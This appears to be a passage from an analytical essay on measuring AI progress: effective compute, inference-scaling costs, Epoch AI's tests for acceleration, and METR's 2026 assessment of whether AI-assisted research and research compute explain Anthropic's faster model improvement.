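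Larger experiments would help with some of this, but not where the old method would never catch up. The text used in the experiments for 2019 contains only about 9 billion tokens. In the Chinchilla formula, loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, a bigger model reduces only the A/N^α term. If the amount of text, D, can't grow, the loss never falls below E + B/D^β, and a newer model that does better than that has infinite effective compute relative to the old one. Training on the same text several times helps for a while. METR's three months of adaptation might let the imaginary team collect more text, but then some of the improvement in data counts as part of the old method.

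Old training recipes can also fail outright in very large runs, because the training becomes unstable or the chips run out of memory. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that many newer designs are valuable mainly because they made it possible to use more compute, not necessarily because they saved much. Some improvements also give a model a new ability, such as describing a photograph, which a model that accepts only text can't do however much compute is used to train it.

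In practice, analysts avoid an infinite answer by extrapolating the old method's scaling trend far beyond any model trained with it. Effective compute is therefore least reliable for breakthroughs that let developers do what the old methods couldn't, which are also the advances most likely to be real discontinuities.

### The calendar comes back

Outsiders can't retrain the secret methods of OpenAI or Anthropic, so they usually fall back on a yearly rate. If methods become r times more efficient every year, then:

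log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(training compute) + years × log₁₀(r)

This method doesn't use the new model's score, so it isn't circular. With the right value of r, it can distinguish extra compute from an algorithmic breakthrough, which a chart by date can't.

But effective compute now depends partly on the release date. If algorithms are assumed to become 3 times more efficient each year, a finished model that is kept secret for a year triples in effective compute without changing. The formula also assumes that all developers who release a model on the same day are equally skilled. GPT-5 came out a little over five months after GPT-4.5, so it gets credit for methods only about 1.6 times more efficient, far less than the tenfold saving in pre-training that Epoch AI estimated. GPT-5 would therefore still look like an anomaly, even though the cause is known.

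Whether a model is ahead of or behind trend can depend on the choice of r. Suppose, as before, that compute usually grows fivefold a year and the best score rises 14 points. If a developer keeps its compute flat for a year, the expected gain is 5.7 points when r is 3, 8.2 points when r is 10, and 10 points when r is 60. A model that gained 8 points would be ahead of trend if r is 3, roughly on trend if r is 10, and behind if r is 60.

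## Compute used to run the model, and the speed-up of 2024

A fixed yearly rate of algorithmic progress can't account for a change in speed, and progress seems to have sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Epoch AI also estimates that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. METR's own figures from January 2026 show a bigger change, with horizons doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019.

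Part of the contrast comes from a lull just before the speed-up. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, 7 points above GPT-3.5 from the year before. Thirteen months later the best score was only 127.3, and nineteen months after that it was 154. Starting the old trend at GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 would therefore give a much larger speed-up. GPT-4's score is also very uncertain, with a range from 114.6 to 132.7.

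### Epoch AI's test of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the speed-up in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Curves with more adjustable numbers usually fit past data better even when they predict badly, so Epoch AI judged each curve on data left out of the fit. It fitted the curves to the earliest models, measured the curves' errors over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as keeping only record-setting models or only the main releases from three big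 companies, and the broad conclusions stayed the same.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But on any single measure, several upward-bending curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. The shape of the trend matters for forecasts, because two straight lines imply a single speed-up, while a curve that keeps bending upward implies that progress will speed up again.

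WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a speed-up would be hard to detect.

The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. They are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

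### Longer training and longer answers

In 2024, developers began to follow pre-training with much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as a sum with a known result or a program that has to pass tests. The model writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, and if the answer is right, training makes that kind of reasoning more likely. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model.

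The new recipe uses compute for reinforcement learning and for longer answers, and a chart against pre-training compute leaves out both. Suppose a developer adds reinforcement learning worth 1% of the pre-training compute, and the finished model writes 30 times as much for each answer. Pre-training compute is unchanged, and total training compute rises by 0.004 orders of magnitude, for which the frontier trend predicts a gain of less than 0.1 ECI points. Running compute rises by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, but a chart against either measure of training compute leaves that out, so a large improvement would look like a breakthrough.

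In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the gains due to new training from those due to longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths. The older model's distance below the line measured the benefit of the new training at equal length, and the rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

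| Benchmark | Gain at equal length, in percentage points | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, gaining the extra 28 points took up to 30 times as many tokens. These tokens add to the cost of every answer, whereas the developer pays for training only once.

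Ord's split depends on whether the gains from longer answers are credited to training or to the compute used to run the model. He agrees that reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of longer answers. The older model might have written answers 30 times as long and gained little, much as Crazy Stone couldn't have made use of AlphaGo's 280 GPUs. So his figures are good evidence about why the model costs more to run, but not about how much it would have improved without the new training.

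### Did the speed-up start too early?

The dates don't fit this explanation neatly. Epoch AI dated the break in the ECI to five months before the release of o1-preview, and the break in METR's series to a month after it. But another analysis of METR's series put the break in February or March 2024. When that analysis was repeated thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, 95% of the breaks fell before the middle of May.

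However, the usual method can put a break too early. Analysts often fit a line that bends but has no gap. Suppose scores were rising by s₁ points a year, and a new recipe adds J points at once and raises the slope to s₂. The fitted line will tend to bend near the point where the old and new lines cross, which is

J / (s₂ − s₁)

years before the new recipe arrived. With Epoch AI's slopes of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for the frontier since September 2024, a jump of 3.3 points would put the bend five months early, in April 2024. Epoch AI's test of four measures did find a one-off jump alongside the steeper slope.

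But progress also seems to have sped up among models that don't reason at length. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model of this older kind released in April 2025, scored 137.4 on the ECI, 10 points more than the best model of a year earlier. That is well above the usual 6 points a year. However, GPT-4.1 scored less than 12 points above GPT-4, which came out 25 months earlier, for an average of 5.5 points a year. GPT-4.1 could therefore be on the old trend, with fast progress in 2024 making up for slow progress in 2023.

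Reinforcement learning may also have improved models before they began to reason at length. Some people suspected this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming when it came out in June 2024. Epoch AI warns that reasoning models can't be cleanly separated from others, because reinforcement learning, the compute used to run models, and written reasoning all increased within a few months of each other.

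The early dates are evidence against long reasoning as the only cause of the speed-up, but they are too uncertain to rule it out as the main cause.

### How long the cheap gains can last

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning can't keep growing this cheaply. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more compute to run the model raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so a developer would need 10,000 times more of it to match the gain from 100 times more compute to run the model.

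Later models fitted this pattern. OpenAI's o3 used about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and could match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. Ord's rule predicts this, since half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.

This was still an efficient use of compute, because reinforcement learning started as such a small part of training. The table shows Ord's reasoning over four tenfold steps, with pre-training compute set to 1.

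| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

On Ord's account, each step would bring roughly the same improvement, but the first would increase total training compute by 9% and the last would multiply it by more than nine. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4, released in July 2025, already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In November 2025, Ord estimated that developers had increased reinforcement learning compute about a million-fold while at most doubling total training compute. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total by about a million.

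Ord thought another tenfold or hundredfold increase might bring a jump or two beyond GPT-5. After that, he expected most gains from this approach to come from longer and longer answers, which make models more expensive to use.

A one-off speed-up would still leave models permanently ahead of where they would have been. If the ECI rises 14 points a year for two years instead of about 7.4, it ends up about 13 points higher, which is nearly two years of progress at the old pace. After the speed-up ended, a chart by date would show scores rising at the old rate again, but from a higher level.

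Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord's slopes come from only a few points. A better training algorithm can also change the slope. In one study the paper cites, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable benchmarks, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

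This is a serious objection, because doubling the slope would remove the whole disadvantage that Ord found, but it doesn't change the arithmetic in the table. Once reinforcement learning makes up most of the training cost, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost almost tenfold, however much the model improves.

So far, the ECI shows no clear sign of a slowdown. A year after Ord's paper, Epoch AI's dashboard still showed a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. This doesn't refute Ord, because he allowed for further jumps, and an average over two years could hide a slowdown in the last few months. But anyone who expected the speed-up to end soon after GPT-5 should now be less confident.

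### Running costs and human wages

METR's time horizon isn't adjusted for how much a model costs to run. METR (2026) explains that Kwa and colleagues gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off. The horizons therefore measure roughly the best a model can do, even if the last small improvement was very expensive.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord tried to estimate the cost of running AI models from a chart METR published with its tests of GPT-5. He divided the cost of each task by the hours a person would need to do it, which gave an hourly rate to compare with a software engineer's $120. The models' lowest hourly rates ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3.

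The models' hourly cost rose steeply as they neared their limits. Grok 4 cost about $13 an hour by the time its performance levelled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On 90-minute tasks, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times the human rate, and failed half of them.

Among these models, those with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls the evidence moderate. The chart included few models, and he suspects that METR's cost estimates for OpenAI's models were several times too high. If so, o3 might have been cheaper than a person.

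*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers another explanation for rising costs, which is that longer tasks take more work, whether a model or a person does them. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $12 when a person would charge $120. If its successor does an eight-hour task for $96, that is eight times as much, but still a tenth of the $960 a person would charge. If the successor needs $480 instead, it costs half as much as a person, and a few more such increases relative to the human cost would make models too expensive to be useful.

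By this standard, progress counts as coming from greater spending on running compute only if the model's cost rises relative to a person's. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 did not involve such a rise. But some advances, such as those behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably did depend on spending much more relative to human cost. Redwood's charts illustrate the argument with made-up data, so they aren't evidence that costs behaved this way.

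Ord largely agrees about the standard. He says that if task lengths and costs both tripled every year, a model would stay equally competitive with people. The two sides mostly disagree about how costs have changed, and comparing doubling times would help settle that. If the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does, Ord is right to worry. His hourly rates are the best measurements here, but they come from one chart with doubtful prices.

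In July 2026, METR (2026) made a more careful comparison on a single problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then had AI agents work on the March 2026 record in six runs and measured their improvement per dollar.

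The better models found real improvements, but their progress soon slowed. METR calculated the budget above which a person would do better than the agent, and got values from $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were at the bottom of that range, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. For the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the budget was in the thousands of dollars.

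This result supports both Ord's view that returns diminish within each model and Redwood's idea that better models push the limit further out. But it comes from only one problem, and the human costs are rough estimates. The agents' experiments also made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up was inefficient.

### Cost per task as an axis

Another approach is to plot the compute used to run a model on the horizontal axis. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, uses cost as the measure. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each model's score against its cost per task, and joins the points for one model at different levels of reasoning. These lines typically flatten as the amount of reasoning increases.

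A chart like this can show that a newer model is worse than an older one. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, ARC Prize recorded 6.5% for o3 at 83 cents per task. OpenAI's later o3-pro scored 4.9% and cost about nine times as much, at $7.55 per task.

GPT-6 Astra scores 14 points higher on Artificial Analysis's index at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, but costs 4.4 times as much per task. An analyst who plots Astra by date or by training compute has to choose one setting, and that choice could determine whether the model appears to be ahead of the trend.

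Cost doesn't capture every difference in how a model runs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with software that let it carry forward its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 also compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a person needs, because a cheap model could still need far more attempts to solve a puzzle.

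Even a fair comparison at equal cost can give different results at different budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) by giving models between ten and a thousand times more tokens than benchmarks usually allow. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and tests of cybersecurity. The newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

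If testers keep a small budget fixed for years, a chart by date can increasingly understate what the best models can do. Raising the budget every year means that some of the improvement will come from the extra spending. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing old and new models across the same wide range of budgets.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with token prices from across the market to calculate what it cost to run each benchmark on each model. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

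These opposite trends explain much of the disagreement between Ord and Epoch AI about how long high costs will last. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about 3-fold, a rate of 5-fold a year. At the faster rate of 10-fold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

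So high costs may delay the use of a new ability only for a short time. Even so, forecasting when a model will first manage a task is different from forecasting when people will be able to afford to use it for that task. Epoch AI also warns that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real work.

Gundlach and colleagues also asked how much progress would remain if spending stayed the same. They fitted a trend by date alone, then another that included the price of running the benchmark:

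logit(score) = constant + b × date + p × log(price)

The logit stretches percentages near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to move. If adding price to the equation shrinks b, some of the apparent progress went along with higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, b shrank by about half. It shrank much less on AIME problems and on SWE-bench Verified, though the SWE-bench data covered only 19 models.

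The AIME result seems to conflict with Ord's finding that longer reasoning produced 92% of the gain on a similar set of problems. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped on AIME without directly raising the cost of running a model. The units probably matter too, since Ord counted tokens for two models from one company, while Gundlach and colleagues counted dollars across many models. A small model that reasons at length can cost less than a large one that answers at once, so using 30 times as many tokens doesn't necessarily cost 30 times as much.

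## Compute used for research, and Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025

Most of the leading AI companies sped up in 2024. In 2026, people began to argue about whether one of them, Anthropic, had sped up again. A larger training run may explain the model that started the argument, but it doesn't seem to explain what came after. One possible explanation is the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments.

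### Claude Mythos Preview

The leap people saw in Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, probably with more benchmarks than the original. According to Todd, Mythos looked like about six months of progress in two. It scored roughly 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, while two months at the earlier pace would have added fewer than 3.

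Epoch AI had not yet scored Mythos, so outsiders converted Anthropic's figures to the ECI's scale and got about 161, which is close to trend. As a rough check, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and eight months at 14 points a year would bring the best score to about 159. Todd says 161 is probably slightly too high, because he has heard that Anthropic tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry's claims, also thought Mythos was not far off trend.

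Todd's best guess was that the two indexes disagree because Anthropic's includes more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. But a reader of his essay pointed out that both charts use the same Anthropic data, and changing the units can't remove a jump. The charts differ because the converted one also includes models from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic had been behind on the ECI. So Mythos could be a large jump for Anthropic but an ordinary step for the industry.

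The size of the leap also depends on which date the chart uses. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. The model represents six months of progress in two months if plotted at its April announcement, or in four months if plotted in June. If Anthropic could have released it in February, the gain came almost at the same time as Opus 4.6.

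### Four explanations for one model

Todd suggests four explanations for Mythos. The first is chance, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The second is that Anthropic increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring gains forward at a rate it couldn't sustain. The third is that models are learning general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, so each improvement makes the next one easier. The fourth is that AI is making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they now make progress three times as fast. Todd finds the first two most plausible but can't rule out the others.

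His evidence for a larger training run is the fivefold rise in price. If the model was five times larger, training it on the same amount of text would have taken five times the compute. Within the LLaMA family, ECI rises 9 points per order of magnitude of compute, so a fivefold increase would add about 6 points, most of the 8-point jump. Across frontier models, ECI rises 20 points per order of magnitude, which predicts a gain of 14 points. Mythos would then be above trend by date but below trend by compute, like the developer in case A that raised its compute 50-fold.

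This explanation is also consistent with Anthropic catching up to other leading companies. If Ryan Greenblatt's guess about the model's training compute is right, the amount was normal for a leading company, though it may have been a big increase for Anthropic.

Todd doubts that AI-assisted research explains Mythos, because the reported productivity gains weren't large enough. In February, Anthropic's researchers reported that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive at the median. For Mythos, the average was about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the second figure would mean AI was as useful as having employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thinks this very unlikely, and Todd cites his estimate of 1.6 times.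 Todd reckons that a 1.6-fold increase in productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Even if productivity did rise fourfold, Anthropic expected overall progress to be less than twice as fast.

Anthropic also credited the gains behind Mythos to human research rather than AI assistance, though it kept the details secret. Claude Opus 4.7, which the company announced nine days later, was back on the old trend line. If researchers had suddenly become three times faster, Opus 4.7 would probably have benefited at least a little. Its return to trend is unsurprising if Mythos was special because of its size, since Opus 4.7 is a smaller model.

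Anthropic calculated how much faster its models' scores were rising under two assumptions about when the speed-up began. If it began with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it began with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate relies almost entirely on Mythos, and one model can't establish a new trend. Later models would show whether either rate continued.

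### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on those later models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

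METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal information than outsiders normally do. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what it saw in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, the efficiency of training methods over the years, and what Anthropic spent on running AI agents. The company withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

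METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. In the spring, Anthropic had calculated a speed-up of 1.9 times if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it began with Opus 4.6. METR's estimate is close to the first figure, so scores grew much more slowly after Mythos than the jump had suggested.

Including unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. thezvi notes that with public models alone, someone could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026.

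Including unreleased models accounts for a company withholding its best work, but analysts have to date all models the same way. If they plot older models at their announcement and new ones at the end of training, the new points move left by the company's usual delay between the two, which alone would make the trend line steeper.

The estimate also depends on how analysts calculate it. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. This range is wider than the 95% interval, so the choices matter at least as much as the random scatter in the scores.

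When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's older scores may understate how good its models were at the time, which would make the later rise look too steep and 1.9 too high. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case including them could hide some of Anthropic's real speed-up and make 1.4 too low.

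METR concluded from this and its other evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks". Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that a computer program or a language model can grade these tasks, unlike messier work that is harder to define.

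uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, includes its list of reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, because further automation could speed up research more, and because AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. It could be too high because things other than AI also helped Anthropic's research, because the AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

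The last reason matters when comparing Anthropic with its rivals, because a company that starts slowly and then catches up can double its own rate without becoming faster than anyone else. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, just before progress sped up across the industry, so the doubling is on top of most of that earlier speed-up.

### What outsiders can't check

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement still let METR disclose that it had relied on hidden material. METR accepts that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

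Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry if the speed-up is real, but the redactions also keep outsiders from seeing the evidence most useful for deciding between explanations.

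There was a similar gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. That is very close to 2 given METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds much more definite than the evidence allowed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

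### The speed-up against training compute

METR is "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, so the speed-up should still appear when progress is plotted against training compute instead of date.

Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year both before and after October 2025. If its AECI score used to rise 15 points a year, it rose about 21 points per tenfold increase in compute. At 1.9 times that yearly rate, the score now rises 28.5 points a year, or about 41 points per tenfold increase in compute. The slope therefore increases by the same factor whether the score is plotted against date or compute.

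For training compute alone to explain the change, Anthropic would have had to multiply it by almost 70 in a year instead of the usual 5. In the simple model, each order of magnitude of compute adds 11.9 points, so an extra 13.5 points a year would require a yearly growth factor 14 times larger than usual. METR had the company's internal figures and would almost certainly have noticed such an increase.

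This doesn't rule out Todd's explanation for Mythos, because one model can have an unusually large training run while the company's compute grows at its normal pace over a longer period. But it makes training compute a poor explanation for a faster slope that has lasted a year and includes several models.

In the simple model, Anthropic's position resembles case C, where compute grows as usual and algorithms improve much faster. Algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than 1.9-fold because it is only part of total progress. Algorithms usually contribute about 6 of the 15 points gained each year. To produce the whole speed-up, they would have to contribute almost 20 points a year, more than three times as much. If algorithms had already produced two-thirds of Anthropic's progress, they would need to improve only 2.4 times as fast.

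Algorithmic progress can speed up through a breakthrough or through more research. Researchers can do more if they become more productive or get more compute for experiments. METR thinks AI's help with research caused most of the speed-up by October 2026, perhaps 80%, though it considers this figure very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Even if training compute wasn't one of them, research compute could have been.

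### Tadepalli's argument for research compute

On 28 November 2026, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that METR had given AI too much of the credit. He started from a formula that he took from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress means better training methods. Labour includes work by people and by AI. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and research compute runs the tests. The exponents add to 1, so doubling both labour and research compute doubles the rate of progress, while doubling only one increases it by less.

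| Labour | Research compute | Rate of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose AI makes researchers K times more productive. They have more ideas ready to test, so each extra chip is more valuable to them. If chips cost the same however many the company uses, it does best by using K times as much research compute as well. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

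On a logarithmic scale, AI's direct effect on labour accounts for 55% of that increase and the extra compute for 45%. Tadepalli applied this split to the 80% of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI. AI's direct effect then accounts for 44% of the speed-up (0.55 × 80%) and research compute for 36% (0.45 × 80%). METR attributes the remaining 20% to other causes.

Of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 figure, about 0.4 would come from AI, 0.3 from research compute and 0.2 from everything else. A chart adjusted for research compute would therefore still show Anthropic speeding up, but by about 1.6 times instead of 1.9.

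Some of Anthropic's staff support the idea that compute has become more important. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher from METR's interviews as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another described trying ten ideas to see which would work. Testing ten ideas instead of one takes more compute unless the tests are smaller.

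METR looked for limits on compute for experiments and found no sign that a shortage would hold Anthropic back over the next year. Tadepalli thinks this is because the company can provide more. METR also expected from the start that doubling the rate of progress would require a remarkable increase in other inputs, since research gets harder as the easy improvements run out. A large increase in research compute would be an increase of that kind.

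### Nobody outside knows the inputs

The main weakness in Tadepalli's argument is that he has no measurement of how much Anthropic's research compute grew. He infers the growth from what a sensible company would do. If AI doubled researchers' productivity and compute didn't change, AI would account for the whole increase in the table from 1 to 1.46.

Anthropic may also have found extra research compute expensive, because it would have had to buy more chips or take them from training or paying customers. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, and that market prices for compute rose about 30% in four months after years of decline. With so many customers waiting, each chip moved to research could have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue.

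Barlark reports that Tadepalli considered this and calculated that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5 times whenever the company doubles its research compute. Under the formula, a company with researchers twice as productive would then add only about 23% more compute. Even so, the 80% is AI's share of only the part of the speed-up that AI and compute produce together. If a fifth of the speed-up still has other causes, AI accounts for 64% of the total.

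He also considered whether Anthropic might have been slow to move compute to research. For AI to account for 80% of the joint effect, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. He would be shocked if that were true, since AI companies think constantly about how to use their chips. His reasoning is plausible, but a chip shortage could produce the same result even if no one was careless.

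The exponents are uncertain too. If labour's exponent were 0.9, AI's share of the speed-up would be 72%, not far below METR's figure. Tadepalli thinks such a high value is unlikely because Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to how much it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.5.

A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, allows another rough check. It asked OpenAI's researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If these losses are equally bad, the exponents must be about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute. AI's share at Anthropic would then be only 33%.

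These are quick answers from another company's staff, so there is little reason to trust the exact numbers. But they are broadly consistent with the spending figures, and suggest that compute is at least as important as Tadepalli assumed.

Labour is also hard to measure. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were accurate, software progress would be 12 times as fast if research compute had also grown 12-fold, and 3.9 times as fast if compute had not grown. METR's estimate implies that progress is roughly 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast, so the users are probably overestimating their productivity, or their extra output is less useful than their old output.

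Other evidence gives lower figures. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, and he had to assume the new code was as good and as concise as the old. On that assumption, every model he tried gave a productivity gain above 2. The OpenAI survey suggests about 1.7, because a team that keeps its agents but loses 40% of its staff has the same effective labour as the full team without agents only if the agents multiply each person's output by 1 / 0.6.

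Research compute could become easier to track if companies publish how they allocate their compute, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026. But to test Tadepalli's argument, outsiders need to know how much research compute Anthropic had in October 2025 and a year later. Epoch AI is uncertain even about Anthropic's total compute, except that it was well below OpenAI's at the end of 2025.

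Anthropic's research compute was presumably growing before October 2025, and that growth helped produce the old rate of progress, so only growth beyond the usual amount can explain a speed-up. The formula has no term for research getting harder, so entering the whole increase in compute overstates how much of the speed-up came from compute.

McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish "in the coming weeks" its own analysis of the speed of its progress. Yearly figures for research compute would be the most useful content for this dispute, even if they showed only the growth rate without the amounts.

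### Is compute a rival cause?

Even with perfect data, METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because AI may have caused the growth in compute. Suppose Claude doubles researchers' productivity, Anthropic responds by doubling their compute, and software progress doubles. If Claude had been useless for research, Anthropic would have had no reason to add the compute, and progress would have stayed at its original rate. In that sense, AI caused the whole increase, partly by leading Anthropic to add compute.

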